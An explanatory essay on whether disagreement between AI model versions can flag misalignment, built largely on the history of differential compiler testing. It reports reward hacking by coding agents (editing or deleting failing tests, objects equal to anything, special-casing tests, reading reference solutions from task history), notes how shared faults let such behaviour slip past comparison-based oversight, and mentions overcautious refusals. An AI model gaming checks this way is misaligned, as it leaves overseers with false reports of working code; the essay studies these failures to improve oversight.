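# Disagreement between model versions as a signal for oversight

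## The argument from disagreement and what it assumes

When two versions of an AI model respond differently to the same input, at least one response may be wrong, and a person can notice the difference without knowing the right response. Software engineers have looked for bugs this way for decades. AI developers and researchers now compare models because much of their output is hard to check directly. They worry most about models doing things their developers did not intend, and it is less obvious that a comparison can detect this.

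A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and change code by itself. Suppose a company asks two successive releases of an agent to fix a program that converts times between time zones. The program is failing a test, a short piece of code that runs it and compares the output with an expected value. The older release repairs the faulty line. The newer release changes the expected value in the test file to match what the faulty program already produces. Both then report that every test passes. The manager who receives the work cannot read code and could not judge either program alone, but can see from the lists of changed files that one release changed the program and the other changed the test. The manager still does not know that the older release's repair is right, but an engineer now knows where to look.

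The case is invented, but real coding assistants have behaved similarly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. They built programming tasks in which a test contradicts the written description, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote objects that count as equal to anything, counted the calls to a function so they could return different results for the same input, or wrote a special case for the exact test. This is usually called reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A program can detect an edited test file, and Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, use such a detector as one of their three measures of reward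 hacking. But a special case hidden in the agent's code leaves the test file unchanged, so the manager's lists of changed files would look alike.

Researchers already compare model releases on a larger scale. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating in the records of tasks that both an earlier and a later model had passed. They sorted the tasks where they found cheating by whether only the earlier model, only the later model, or both had cheated. When both had cheated, someone who only compared the two models might have seen nothing wrong.

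### Versions, misalignment and oversight

A language model is a large network of numerical parameters, which a developer adjusts in small steps. In pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and the developer corrects the parameters after each batch of predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a numerical reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. If the model is rewarded when all tests pass, training strengthens anything that makes them pass, including editing the test file.

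Developers save a model's parameters at intervals during training, and each saved state, called a checkpoint, can run as a model on its own. A release is a model that the developer has put into service. Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further on new data or rewards. The resulting model is called a fine-tune, and the original is its base. "Version" covers all of these, as well as models from different developers, provided they are meant to do the same job.

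Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue or do things its developers and users did not intend. It differs from a lack of skill or knowledge, although both can cause the same damage. An agent that tries to repair a time-zone program but gets daylight saving wrong delivers a broken program, and so does an agent that rewrites the test instead. Only the second agent's behavior gives any sign of misalignment, and a reviewer who saw only the broken program could not tell which had happened.

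Oversight means checking what models do and correcting it. People and ordinary programs do some of this work, but other models do a growing share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI oversight" for having language models score other models' outputs and label their training data. According to the paper, this is appealing because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and because the mistakes of more capable models are harder for people to find.

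All checking needs some source of correct answers. Software testers call it an oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. For some programs an oracle is easy to come by. The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, where everybody knows the right answers. For most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious. Barr and colleagues also define a "ground truth" oracle that is always right, but say it is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. In practice testers have partial oracles, such as a set of tests that covers the inputs somebody thought to include.

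Language models make the shortage worse. A request for a legal argument or a large program has many acceptable answers, and a person may need as much expertise to check one as to write it. Tests provide a partial oracle, but an agent with access to the tests it is supposed to pass can tamper with them. Human reviewers and model judges can fill some of the gap, but Efroni warns that both can be unreliable.

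Testers have therefore looked for checks that don't require knowing the right answer. They can state a condition that every correct output must meet, such as that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4. They can run one program twice on related inputs and check whether the outputs are consistent. Or they can run two programs that ought to agree and treat any disagreement as a possible bug, which is called differential testing. The second program can be an earlier version of the same software, which Barr and colleagues list as one source of test oracles. An earlier version used for comparison is a reference version.

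### What follows from a difference, and what from a match

When people compare model versions, they take disagreement to mean that some version is at fault and agreement to mean that the answer is sound. These two conclusions have quite different justifications, though it is easy to treat them as one idea.

If a question has exactly one right answer, two versions that answer it differently cannot both be right. This conclusion is close to pure logic, and it holds however reliable or unreliable the versions are. It does not show which version is wrong, and both may be. A tester with only two versions has no majority to go by, but one with three or more can suspect the odd one out, which is the usual rule in differential testing as described in *JEST* (2021), a project that tests JavaScript engines.

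Agreement between two versions is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the versions tend to make the same errors. Suppose two versions answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% of the questions and one agreed answer in 82 is wrong. If they err on exactly the same questions, they agree on everything and one agreed answer in ten is wrong, the same error rate as either version alone. The second version then adds no information, but the agreement rate is 100% instead of 82%, so someone who saw only that rate would trust the worse pair more.

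Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, supply the vocabulary for this. False agreement, in their definition, is the event that two models both accept the same false claim; more broadly, it is two versions giving the same wrong answer. Coverage is the share of the more accurate version's errors that the other version exposes by disagreeing:

coverage = 1 − (rate at which both err) / (error rate of the more accurate version)

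In the example with unrelated errors, coverage is 1 − 0.01/0.10, or 90%. In the example with identical errors, it is zero. The two cases differ in their error correlation, ρ, which measures how much more often two versions fail on the same inputs than they would by chance. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

Whether a disagreement between two models reveals an error is a separate question from whether the models share weaknesses. Models with a large blind spot in common may still disagree about many arithmetic problems, and at least one of them is wrong each time. If models with entirely separate weaknesses are asked for a poem, they may write different ones without either making an error.

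### Four premises

An overseer who concludes that one of two versions is misaligned because they differ, or that neither is misaligned because they match, has to rely on some or all of the following premises.

1. The versions answer to one standard, so a difference between them means a fault.
2. The fault is misalignment, and not ignorance, noise or an improvement.
3. The versions do not share the fault.
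4. The inputs tried bring the fault out.

The argument assumes a common standard, which is a specification of what every version is supposed to do. According to *SmartOracle* (2026), differential testing with random inputs suits systems that must conform to a shared specification, such as compilers and language runtimes. Even with these systems, somebody has to decide which differences to investigate. The specification itself may contain the mistake, and *JEST* treats it as possibly wrong when most implementations fail a test derived from it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single true oracle for a software system, since one engineer or user may disagree with another about what behaviour is correct.

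A developer's document of principles is the closest thing a language model has to a programming language standard. The AI company Anthropic has published one for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and says that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A mainline Claude model and a specialised one could therefore respond differently even when both behave as Anthropic intends. Unlike a definition of integer addition, a document of principles also allows many good responses to the same request.

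Even if a difference between model versions does mark a fault, the fault may not be misalignment. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) separates ignorance, where a model is wrong and its own probabilities show uncertainty, from confident error, where they show none. The paper's method has a second model read the first one's answer and measures how improbable each word is according to the second model. In the paper's illustration, one model dates the entry of the United States into the Second World War to 1942 and the other assigns that year a low probability, so the answer gets flagged without anyone looking up the date. This is useful for catching wrong answers, but neither ignorance nor confident error amounts to misalignment.

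Noise can make a single model give different answers to the same input. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a model judge that changed some of its verdicts when it was given the same items again, even with its randomness setting at zero. A difference between versions may also be an improvement, if the newer one has stopped making an old mistake.

The comparison does not contain the evidence needed to sort these causes. Luo and colleagues count a suspicious pass as a violation only if they find a concrete way around the evaluation, signs that the agent knowingly chose it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a bearing on the grade. One agent in their records wrote all seven tests a task requested but put them in a new file, while the grading rubric required an existing one. They judged that pass unearned but did not call it cheating. A comparison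 might have flagged both this pass and one obtained by cheating, but telling them apart would have required reading the record.

The argument from disagreement assumes that the checking model and the checked model fail differently. Engineers speak of coincident failure when two or more versions fail on the same input, and of common-mode failure when the coincidence has a shared cause. If both releases of the coding agent had edited the test, their lists would have matched and the manager would have had no reason to call an engineer. Gorbett and colleagues write that the assumption is almost never tested. There is reason to doubt it, because developers draw on much of the same public text, use similar training methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output.

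Comparing versions can reveal a fault only on inputs that trigger it. A version that tends to edit failing tests won't show that habit on a task where no test fails. Zhong and colleagues had to construct contradictory tasks to give every agent an opportunity to cheat. Training can make such inputs harder to find. Anthropic warns that teaching a model to behave well in scenarios resembling a particular safety test can lower its measured misbehaviour on that test without making the model much safer in general. Two versions may then look equally well behaved on the test while one or both remain misaligned elsewhere.

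The premises that the versions share a standard and that misalignment caused the difference matter once a difference has been found. The other two premises determine whether a difference will appear, and so how reassuring it is to find none.

### Three kinds of pair

How safe each premise is depends on what the two versions have in common.

Models from different developers share the least. Their training data and methods overlap to some unknown degree, but different people chose the rewards and wrote the principles. This makes them the most likely to have separate faults, but also the least likely to share a common standard. An outside party can supply a standard for a narrow purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, runs models from several developers through the same scenarios and reports how often each one cheats on ordinary tasks. Most developers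 would accept a rule against cheating for their own models, even if they disagree about other rules.

Successive checkpoints or releases come from one developer, who usually has the same intentions for each but may revise them in between. Checkpoints of a single training run are closer still, because the later one was trained from the earlier one's parameters. A new difference between them helps show when its cause arose. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how staff at the AI company Poolside found that a model in reinforcement learning had improved by 20% over a weekend on one programming benchmark, without a matching rise on others. They suspected a reward hack and found that the model could retrieve the reference solution from the change history left in the task files. But most differences between checkpoints are ones the developer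 wanted, because the purpose of training is to change the model. Any fault that was present before the earlier checkpoint and survived training will be in both.

A fine-tuned model shares all of its base model's training, so any differences between them come from the further training, apart from noise. This makes the pair attractive for model diffing, the systematic search for differences in behaviour or internal workings between two models. However, the base is a doubtful standard for judging the fine-tune, because developers fine-tune a model in order to change its behaviour, and a base fresh from pretraining only continues text and was never meant to follow instructions. The comparison also won't expose a fault that the fine-tune inherited unchanged.

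The more two model versions have in common, the easier it is to find the cause of a difference between them, but the weaker their agreement is as evidence.

Compilers are the best-studied precedent for treating a difference between programs as a sign of a fault, because many of them implement the same written language standard and testers can run the same code through all of them. The best-studied precedent for trusting agreement is N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification and a vote among the programs decides the output. It is well studied because it relies on separately written programs failing independently, and researchers could test that assumption.

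## Differential testing of compilers

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions that a processor can run. Its front end reads the source code, checks it against the rules of the language and converts it to an internal form called the intermediate representation. A series of optimization passes, known as the middle end, then transforms that form to make the program faster or smaller. The back end turns the result into machine instructions. Some compiler bugs are obvious because the compiler crashes. In a miscompilation, or wrong-code bug, the compiler finishes normally and gives no warning, but the instructions don't do what the source code specifies. A programmer who encounters a miscompilation will usually suspect their own code first.

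A machine can generate millions of test programs, but no oracle exists for them. To work out what a random program should print, a person would have to trace every step of its execution. A second compiler can do that work instead, and many exist for C.

### Generated tests at DIGITAL

In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) named the method and described several years of using it at the computer maker DIGITAL. His team ran each generated program through several C compilers and looked for one whose result differed from the others. Most tests found nothing, but machine time was cheap enough to run many of them.

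The quality of the tests mattered a great deal. The team generated tests at seven levels. The lowest was random characters, followed by valid C words in random order and then grammatical programs, and the highest was programs built around a partly written model of realistic code. Random characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler. Valid words exposed one compiler that could not handle a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros, and grammatical programs exposed another that rejected the legal expression `1==1==1`. Comparing outputs became interesting only once the generated programs compiled and ran.

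A program sorted the results. It filed a test as a suspected bug if the compiler under test crashed, since a compiler should never crash, and ignored the test if a comparison compiler crashed. If all the compiled programs finished but their output differed, a person had to examine the results. Some of these differences were false positives, because the C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler. To catch them, the team regenerated each suspicious program with checks around its arithmetic, such as a check for shifting a number by more bits than it has, and discarded the test if a check failed.

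Developers don't want to read 500 lines of random C, so the next step was to reduce the test. A program removed a statement, deleted an `if` clause or replaced a name with 1, then reran the test. It kept the change if the failure persisted and undid it otherwise. It cycled through 23 such transformations until none helped. A test of 500 to 600 lines typically shrank to a few lines, sometimes after 10,000 compilations. McKeeman regarded reduction as the other half of the answer to the oracle problem. Comparing the compilers' results identifies a suspicious test, and reduction makes it short enough for a person to work out which compiler is right.

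Developers of the tested software disliked the method and typically answered bug reports based on random code with "Nobody would do that." McKeeman thought they had a point. A team with a long list of customer complaints gains little from more bug reports, and a random tester keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it. He recommended the method for software with few known errors. At DIGITAL, most of the bugs it found were in the compilers used for comparison.

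### Csmith

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) took the method much further in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. They designed it so that every program has exactly one meaning under the C standard, so any disagreement between compilers points to a bug.

This is difficult because the 1999 C standard contains 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, any of which leaves a program with no defined meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. Adding 1 to the largest number that fits in a signed integer is undefined. The order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function is unspecified. *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* gives a short example of unspecified behaviour in which two widely used compilers, GCC and Clang, produced programs that returned 1 and 2 respectively, and both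 results were correct.

Csmith builds a program from the top down. At each step it picks a language construct at random from a hand-tuned table of probabilities, and picks again if the construct isn't allowed there. It creates variables and functions as it needs them and tracks what each pointer may point to. After each addition it checks that the program is still safe, and removes the new fragment if it isn't. It checks a loop again when it closes it, because a line near the end can make a line near the beginning unsafe on the next pass. If Csmith cannot determine in advance whether a calculation will overflow, it wraps the calculation in a function that checks the numbers first.

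The finished program takes no input and prints one number, a checksum computed from its global variables. The testers compile it with several compilers, run each compiled version and check which checksums differ from the majority. They compare only compilers that make the same choices where the standard leaves the choice to each implementation, such as the width of an integer. About a tenth of the programs seem never to finish, so the testers set a time limit.

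In three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, the collection of compiler components on which Clang is built. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler the group tested crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another, and the commercial ones did both within a few hours.

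CompCert was a partial exception. Its developers had used machine-checked proofs to show that most of its transformations preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which the proofs did not cover, and two cases in which the formal description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. After the main developer extended the proofs, about six years of processor time spent testing the development version produced no wrong-code errors. Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. In CompCert's case, a separate argument that the compiler was correct supported the long run without disagreement, and most software has no such argument.

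The evidence is mixed on the old complaint that nobody writes such code. At least eight times, application developers reported a wrong-code bug that the Csmith group had already reported. But *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), a study of systems that run a program and produce a cryptographic proof of the result, compiled real projects with and without fixes for known compiler bugs. In 447 of 552 cases (81%), the faulty and repaired compilers produced byte-for-byte identical output. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) found a similar result for Clang and packages of the Debian operating system. Comparing versions on ordinary inputs would usually miss such faults.

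A test can also execute the faulty part of a compiler without exposing the bug. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to the existing test suites of GCC and Clang, the share of the compilers' lines of code that the tests executed rose by less than half a percentage point. Csmith still found bugs that those suites had missed, presumably because its programs executed the same lines in new combinations.

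### Comparing successive releases

Testers can also compare a compiler with an earlier version of itself. McKeeman suggested this for a company that is replacing an old compiler with a new one and doesn't want to upset customers who rely on the old behaviour. The comparison flags every changed result, whether or not the change is correct.

In a large experiment of this kind, Yang and colleagues generated a million programs and compiled each with ten releases of LLVM and eleven of GCC, at five optimization levels. LLVM 2.2 produced wrong code for 0.17% of the programs. The rate rose to 0.94% in release 2.3 and 7.5% in release 2.4, then fell to 0.18% in release 2.5 and 0.0002% by release 2.8. Between releases 2.2 and 2.4, LLVM's crash rate fell from 4.7% to 0.7%, so someone who tracked only crashes would have thought the compiler was improving.

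A rate like this doesn't show how many bugs caused the failures, and the researchers had no automatic way to match failing programs to bugs. A single common bug could account for most of the jump. *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2016) examined five GCC bugs. One had caused failures in 877 test programs, and three had each caused a failure in only one. A later comparison of old and new compilers, *Are Compilers Getting More or Less Reliable?*, found that all four crashes of the then-current GCC were variants of one known problem.

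Yang and colleagues describe a bug in the copy of GCC that came with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux. At every optimization level, it miscompiled a two-variable function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. Ubuntu's copy contained many modifications, and the original GCC did not have the bug, so comparing the two compilers on this function would have exposed it.

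*Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) traces a GCC miscompilation to code written in 2006 or earlier. Comparing recent releases could not have revealed it. A single search can find both recent and old faults. Among the crashes described in *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025), LLVM's developers identified one as a regression, meaning that something had stopped working, and GCC's developers traced another to a change more than three years old.

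### Whether compilers make the same mistakes

Yang and colleagues looked for mistakes that unrelated compilers shared. They never saw a majority of compilers give the same wrong result, or even two unrelated compilers produce the same incorrect output for a Csmith program. They contrasted this with Knight and Leveson's experiment on N-version programming, in which separately written programs often failed together. They conceded that they would not notice if all the compilers were wrong in the same way. But an error shared by only some compilers would have produced a disagreement, and the researchers checked the program behind each reported failure by hand.

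Their explanation was that most compiler bugs are in passes that work on an intermediate representation, and that these representations differ widely between compilers. In one LLVM bug they found, the compiler shortened the test "x equals 0 or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. LLVM's safety check allowed this because it compared 0 with −3 as unsigned numbers, and −3 then counts as a very large number. Another compiler has its own intermediate representations and safety checks, so its developers are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same point.

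If the explanation is right, compilers should share mistakes where this diversity is missing, such as in how developers interpret the language standard. Csmith was built to find bugs in the middle end instead, and its authors call it rather poor at finding departures from the standard. In 2011 it also did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions or recursive functions.

Hao Zhong's *Enriching Compiler Testing with Real Program from Bug Report* (2022) compared the front ends of GCC and Clang. Zhong's tool collected programs from 9,708 resolved bug reports for GCC and 3,213 for Clang, and ran them through current versions of both compilers, looking only for programs that one accepted and the other rejected. In one case, GCC's developers had fixed a bug after users complained that GCC accepted an invalid two-line program. Clang still accepted the program, and its developers fixed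 the bug a day after Zhong reported it. Before GCC's fix, both compilers presumably accepted the program, so comparing them would not have revealed the bug.

Zhong filed 156 reports and counts 103 as confirmed, although the paper's breakdown lists seven of these as unconfirmed and 29 as duplicates of known bugs. Developers rejected the other 53, some because the C++ standard did not settle the question. Annoyance may also have led to some rejections. On a day when dozens of reports arrived, developers suspected that no real user was behind them and marked many as invalid or duplicate. In nearly all the bugs, a compiler either accepted an invalid program (59) or rejected a valid one (33).

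In two of the examples, a majority vote would have wrongly identified Clang as the faulty compiler, when it was the only one of the four that was right. In one, GCC and the compilers from Intel and Microsoft all accepted an invalid program that creates a small unnamed function. In the other, the same three compilers rejected a valid program involving overloaded functions.

These results do not give a rate of shared failure, because the programs came from bug reports and each had already caused trouble for at least one compiler. Zhong also did not run the compiled programs to look for wrong results. The shared errors were in the part of the compiler that interprets the language, which fits Yang and colleagues' explanation but limits their finding to the kind of fault Csmith was designed to provoke.

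Cuoq (2013) recalls in *The problem with differential testing...* that John Regehr, who helped develop Csmith, eventually used it to find a program on which six C implementations split three against three. The program compared a negative number with a one-bit field, and the compilers applied different conversion rules even with optimization turned off. Cuoq considered one answer correct, which would mean that three compilers shared an error, but the wording of the C standard left some room for argument.

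Cuoq also found two compilers that made the same floating-point error. His program multiplied pairs of numbers at two levels of precision and looked for pairs where the rounded results differed. It printed nothing, because Apple's versions of GCC and Clang had both reduced the comparison to a test of whether a number differed from itself. Both seemed to use LLVM as their back end, so this may have been one bug in shared code. Yang and colleagues had limited their finding to unrelated compilers for this reason. Compilers with different names can share code. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, all three pairs of compilers came from a single development version of the Rust compiler, which includes LLVM.

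Two teams can also take the same idea from a published source. *Counterexamples and Proof Loophole for the C/C++ to POWER and ARMv7 Trailing-Sync* (2016) examined recipes for translating operations on memory shared by several processor cores. The proof of correctness for one recipe had a gap. Neither GCC nor Clang used that exact recipe, but for Power processors both used the main alternative. The paper concludes that both recipes were incorrect under the rules for C and C++ at the time, and it leaves open whether the recipes or the rules should change. Because the two compilers had made the same choice, testers who compared how they handled these operations would have seen agreement.

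The most recent evidence is Regehr's (2026) test of Claude's C Compiler, which an AI model wrote. An earlier test had found that it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs. Regehr used a second generator, YARPGen, which can predict what its own programs should print. He found 11 bugs, and another AI model repaired them. About 200,000 further tests with each generator then found no miscompilations. Most of the bugs were mistakes someone might make when implementing C without reading the standard closely. Regehr did not think his group had ever found a bug like these in GCC, where random testing mostly finds faults in the optimizer. He did not report whether any other compiler had the same bugs. But different intermediate representations do not prevent misreadings of the standard, and he noted that the model that made the repairs had many existing C compilers in its training data.

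### What to compare a compiler with

A tester can choose what to compare a compiler against. Chen and colleagues evaluated three options on GCC 4.4.3 and LLVM 2.6, using programs from Csmith.

Chen and colleagues first compared GCC and LLVM with each other and used Intel's compiler to decide which was wrong. They also compared each compiler with itself at different optimization levels, from none to the most aggressive. Finally, they used a technique called equivalence modulo inputs, which changes the program instead of the compiler. The tester runs a program on some input and records which statements never execute. Deleting some of these statements cannot change the correct output for that input, but it can change how the compiler analyses and optimizes the rest. If the original and the shortened variant print different results for that input, the compiler has a bug. They made eight variants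 of each program.

Each method ran for 90 hours on the same sequence of programs. Because one bug can make hundreds of programs fail, the authors counted each later change to the compiler's code that fixed failures as one bug.

| Comparison | Bugs found in 90 hours | Bugs unrelated to optimization level | Programs tested | Bugs found when all methods used the same programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
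| Another compiler | 26 | 5 | about 28,000 | 34 |
| Other optimization levels | 31 | 0 | 63,000 to 64,000 per compiler | 28 |
| Equivalent variants | 16 | 0 | about 5,000 per compiler | 16 |

Comparing optimization levels found the most bugs because it was fast. It needed five compilations per program, against 11 for comparing compilers and 45 for comparing program variants. When all three methods used the same programs, comparing compilers found the most bugs.

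The five bugs in the middle column were all in LLVM, and they were found only by comparing it with another compiler, the comparison partner that shared the least code with it. The zero for optimization levels follows from the authors' definition, which called a bug unrelated to optimization if changing the level did not expose it. Still, these were real faults that LLVM had at every level, so its outputs matched across levels and were wrong.

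The other two methods each found bugs that no other method found in the time available. Comparing optimization levels found seven, and the variants found five. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, Intel's compiler could have shared a bug with one of the two compilers it was used to check. To reduce that risk, they ran Intel's compiler with optimization turned off.

*RVISmith* (2025) found a similar ranking when it tested compilers on instructions that process many numbers at once. Comparing compilers and comparing optimization levels could detect all the previously unknown bugs it found. Comparing equivalent programs compiled by one compiler at one level revealed only four, all crashes that a tester could have noticed without a comparison.

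## When versions may differ without fault

A difference between compilers points to a compiler bug only if the test program has one correct meaning, so Csmith is designed to generate programs without undefined behaviour. Most requests to a language model, however, have many acceptable answers, so two models that write different letters of condolence may both have done well.

### Innocent causes of difference

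A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It scores every possible next token, and software converts the scores to probabilities and usually uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. At any higher setting, the same model can give conflicting answers to the same prompt.

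Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. If a tester took one response from each of two identical models with that spread, the labels would differ about 60% of the time (1 − 0.50² − 0.35² − 0.15²). Even at temperature zero, one model's label changed on 81 requests, and the judge alone caused at least nine of those changes. A tester therefore needs repeated samples and a statistical test before attributing a difference to the versions.

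Models also differ in style. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to decline a request without elaborating, while Claude models usually explained a refusal and suggested other ways to help.

Other differences come from choices that the specification leaves open. One user in the study wanted instructions for building self-defence tools. The OpenAI models all refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found every response compliant with OpenAI's specification, although some were clearly more useful. In another scenario, an internet company was deciding whether to charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued that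 the lower price was fairer, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Zhang and colleagues say in their summary of the work that this question has no objectively correct answer.

Two models can also differ because one is more capable, but testers cannot assume that the less capable one is at fault. When a user requested code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is the name of a standard feature, the larger models refused and the smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

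Finally, versions may differ because the newer one is better. A user in the study had a programming assignment due the next day and wanted a short function to sort a list. Three older Claude models offered to teach the user instead of supplying the code. Zhang and colleagues count this as excessive caution and report that later Claude models are much less prone to refusing benign requests. A tester who used one of the older models as the reference version would flag the newer ones for answering. But a school that had bought the model as a tutor might prefer the old behaviour, so whether the change is an improvement depends on the standard used to judge it.

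### The consistent comparison problem

Correct programs can disagree even when the specification seems to allow only one answer. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) traces this to the limited number of digits computers keep when they store numbers. Because of this limit, two correct programs that do the same calculation in a different order can get slightly different results. Usually this does no harm. But if each program compares its result with a threshold and the results fall on opposite sides, the programs may produce completely different outputs.

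Suppose a specification requires a program to open a relief valve if the average of three pressure readings exceeds 100.0. Two programs round every result to one decimal place, and the readings are 99.9, 100.1 and 100.1.

- Program A adds the readings and divides by three. It gets 300.1 / 3 = 100.03, rounds this to 100.0 and leaves the valve shut.
- Program B divides each reading by three and then adds. It gets 33.3 + 33.4 + 33.4 = 100.1 and opens the valve.

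The two averages differ by 0.1, and an engineer would accept either. Nobody could call an open valve and a shut one approximately equal.

Adding a tolerance only moves the threshold at which the programs can disagree. If both programs open the valve only when the average exceeds 100.0 by more than 0.1, the threshold becomes 100.1. With readings of 100.1, 100.1 and 100.2, program A gets 100.1 and program B gets 100.2, so they disagree again. Rounding more coarsely fails too, because two close numbers can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of a textbook on fault-tolerant software, gives the general theorem that, unless the programs communicate, the only procedure that always turns two nearby numbers into the same number is one that turns all numbers into a single constant. If 100.0 and 100.1 must give the same result,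 and so must 100.1 and 100.2, then repeating this step shows that every number must give the same result.

With three programs and one threshold, two programs will still agree and can outvote the third. A second threshold can split those two, producing three different outputs that would all have been acceptable. The chapter attributes this to the specification, which would have to define every intermediate result to the last digit to prevent it.

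How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the programs store. Programs that choose an aircraft's flight mode from its height above ground will soon agree again, because each keeps checking the height. If one program marks a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on, while the others keep using it, they may never agree again, although none of them has a fault. Brilliant and her co-authors proposed that each program should signal the voter when a comparison was too close to be reliable. The voter then ignores that program's result, so the system has fewer working versions until the comparison is no longer too close.

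A language model makes this kind of comparison whenever the software picks the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercially hosted models give varying answers even at temperature zero. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on different numbers and types of processors and with different batch sizes (the number of requests handled together). These changes alter the order in which the processors add numbers, which changes the rounding. Two answers to the same question were identical until they reached a point where two words had similar probabilities. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Across 12 set-ups, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation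 of about nine percentage points. That variation disappeared when the computer stored numbers with more digits.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the leading scores must be for batching to change a model's top choice. They ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32, and compared its top choice at 32,640 points. The choice changed at 62 points, and at all of them the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all the points had scores that close. Such changes are rare for any one token, but a long answer contains many tokens. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of a model's answers differed somewhere between the two conditions before the researchers retrained it to widen the gaps between scores.

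The same thing can happen when models decide whether to refuse. Suppose two models each estimate the probability that a request would help someone do harm, and refuse if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Real models may not compute anything this simple. The first model's threshold is 0.50 and the second's is 0.55. A user asks how to open a padlock without the key, and both models put the probability of harm at 0.52. The first refuses and the second gives full instructions, though they estimate the risk identically and their thresholds differ by only 0.05. Two models with the same threshold of 0.50 would also respond differently if their estimates were 0.49 and 0.51.

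How often these two models disagree depends on which requests they are given. If the estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the models disagree on 5% of requests. If a tester picks only borderline requests, with estimates between 0.40 and 0.60, the models disagree on 25%, although neither model has changed. In ordinary use, where most requests are plainly harmless, the rate would be far below 5%.

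Larsen's results are consistent with this. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, while none of 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen's explanation is that the line between harmful and harmless is vague for copyright, while safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm. The four models' overall refusal rates ranged from 78.5% to 92.5%.

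A single disagreement over a borderline request is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Sampling each model several times can show whether either was close to its threshold, which is the same purpose the programs' warning to the voter serves. If one model consistently helps with a request that is far from borderline, a small difference in thresholds can't explain the disagreement.

### When the fault is in the input

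A disagreement can also reveal a fault in what the versions received. Li and Su (2023), in *Finding Unstable Code via Compiler-Driven Differential Testing*, reversed the usual compiler test by assuming that the compilers were correct and looking for bugs in the programs being compiled. Their method, CompDiff, compiles one program in several ways, runs the results on the same input and reports any difference in output.

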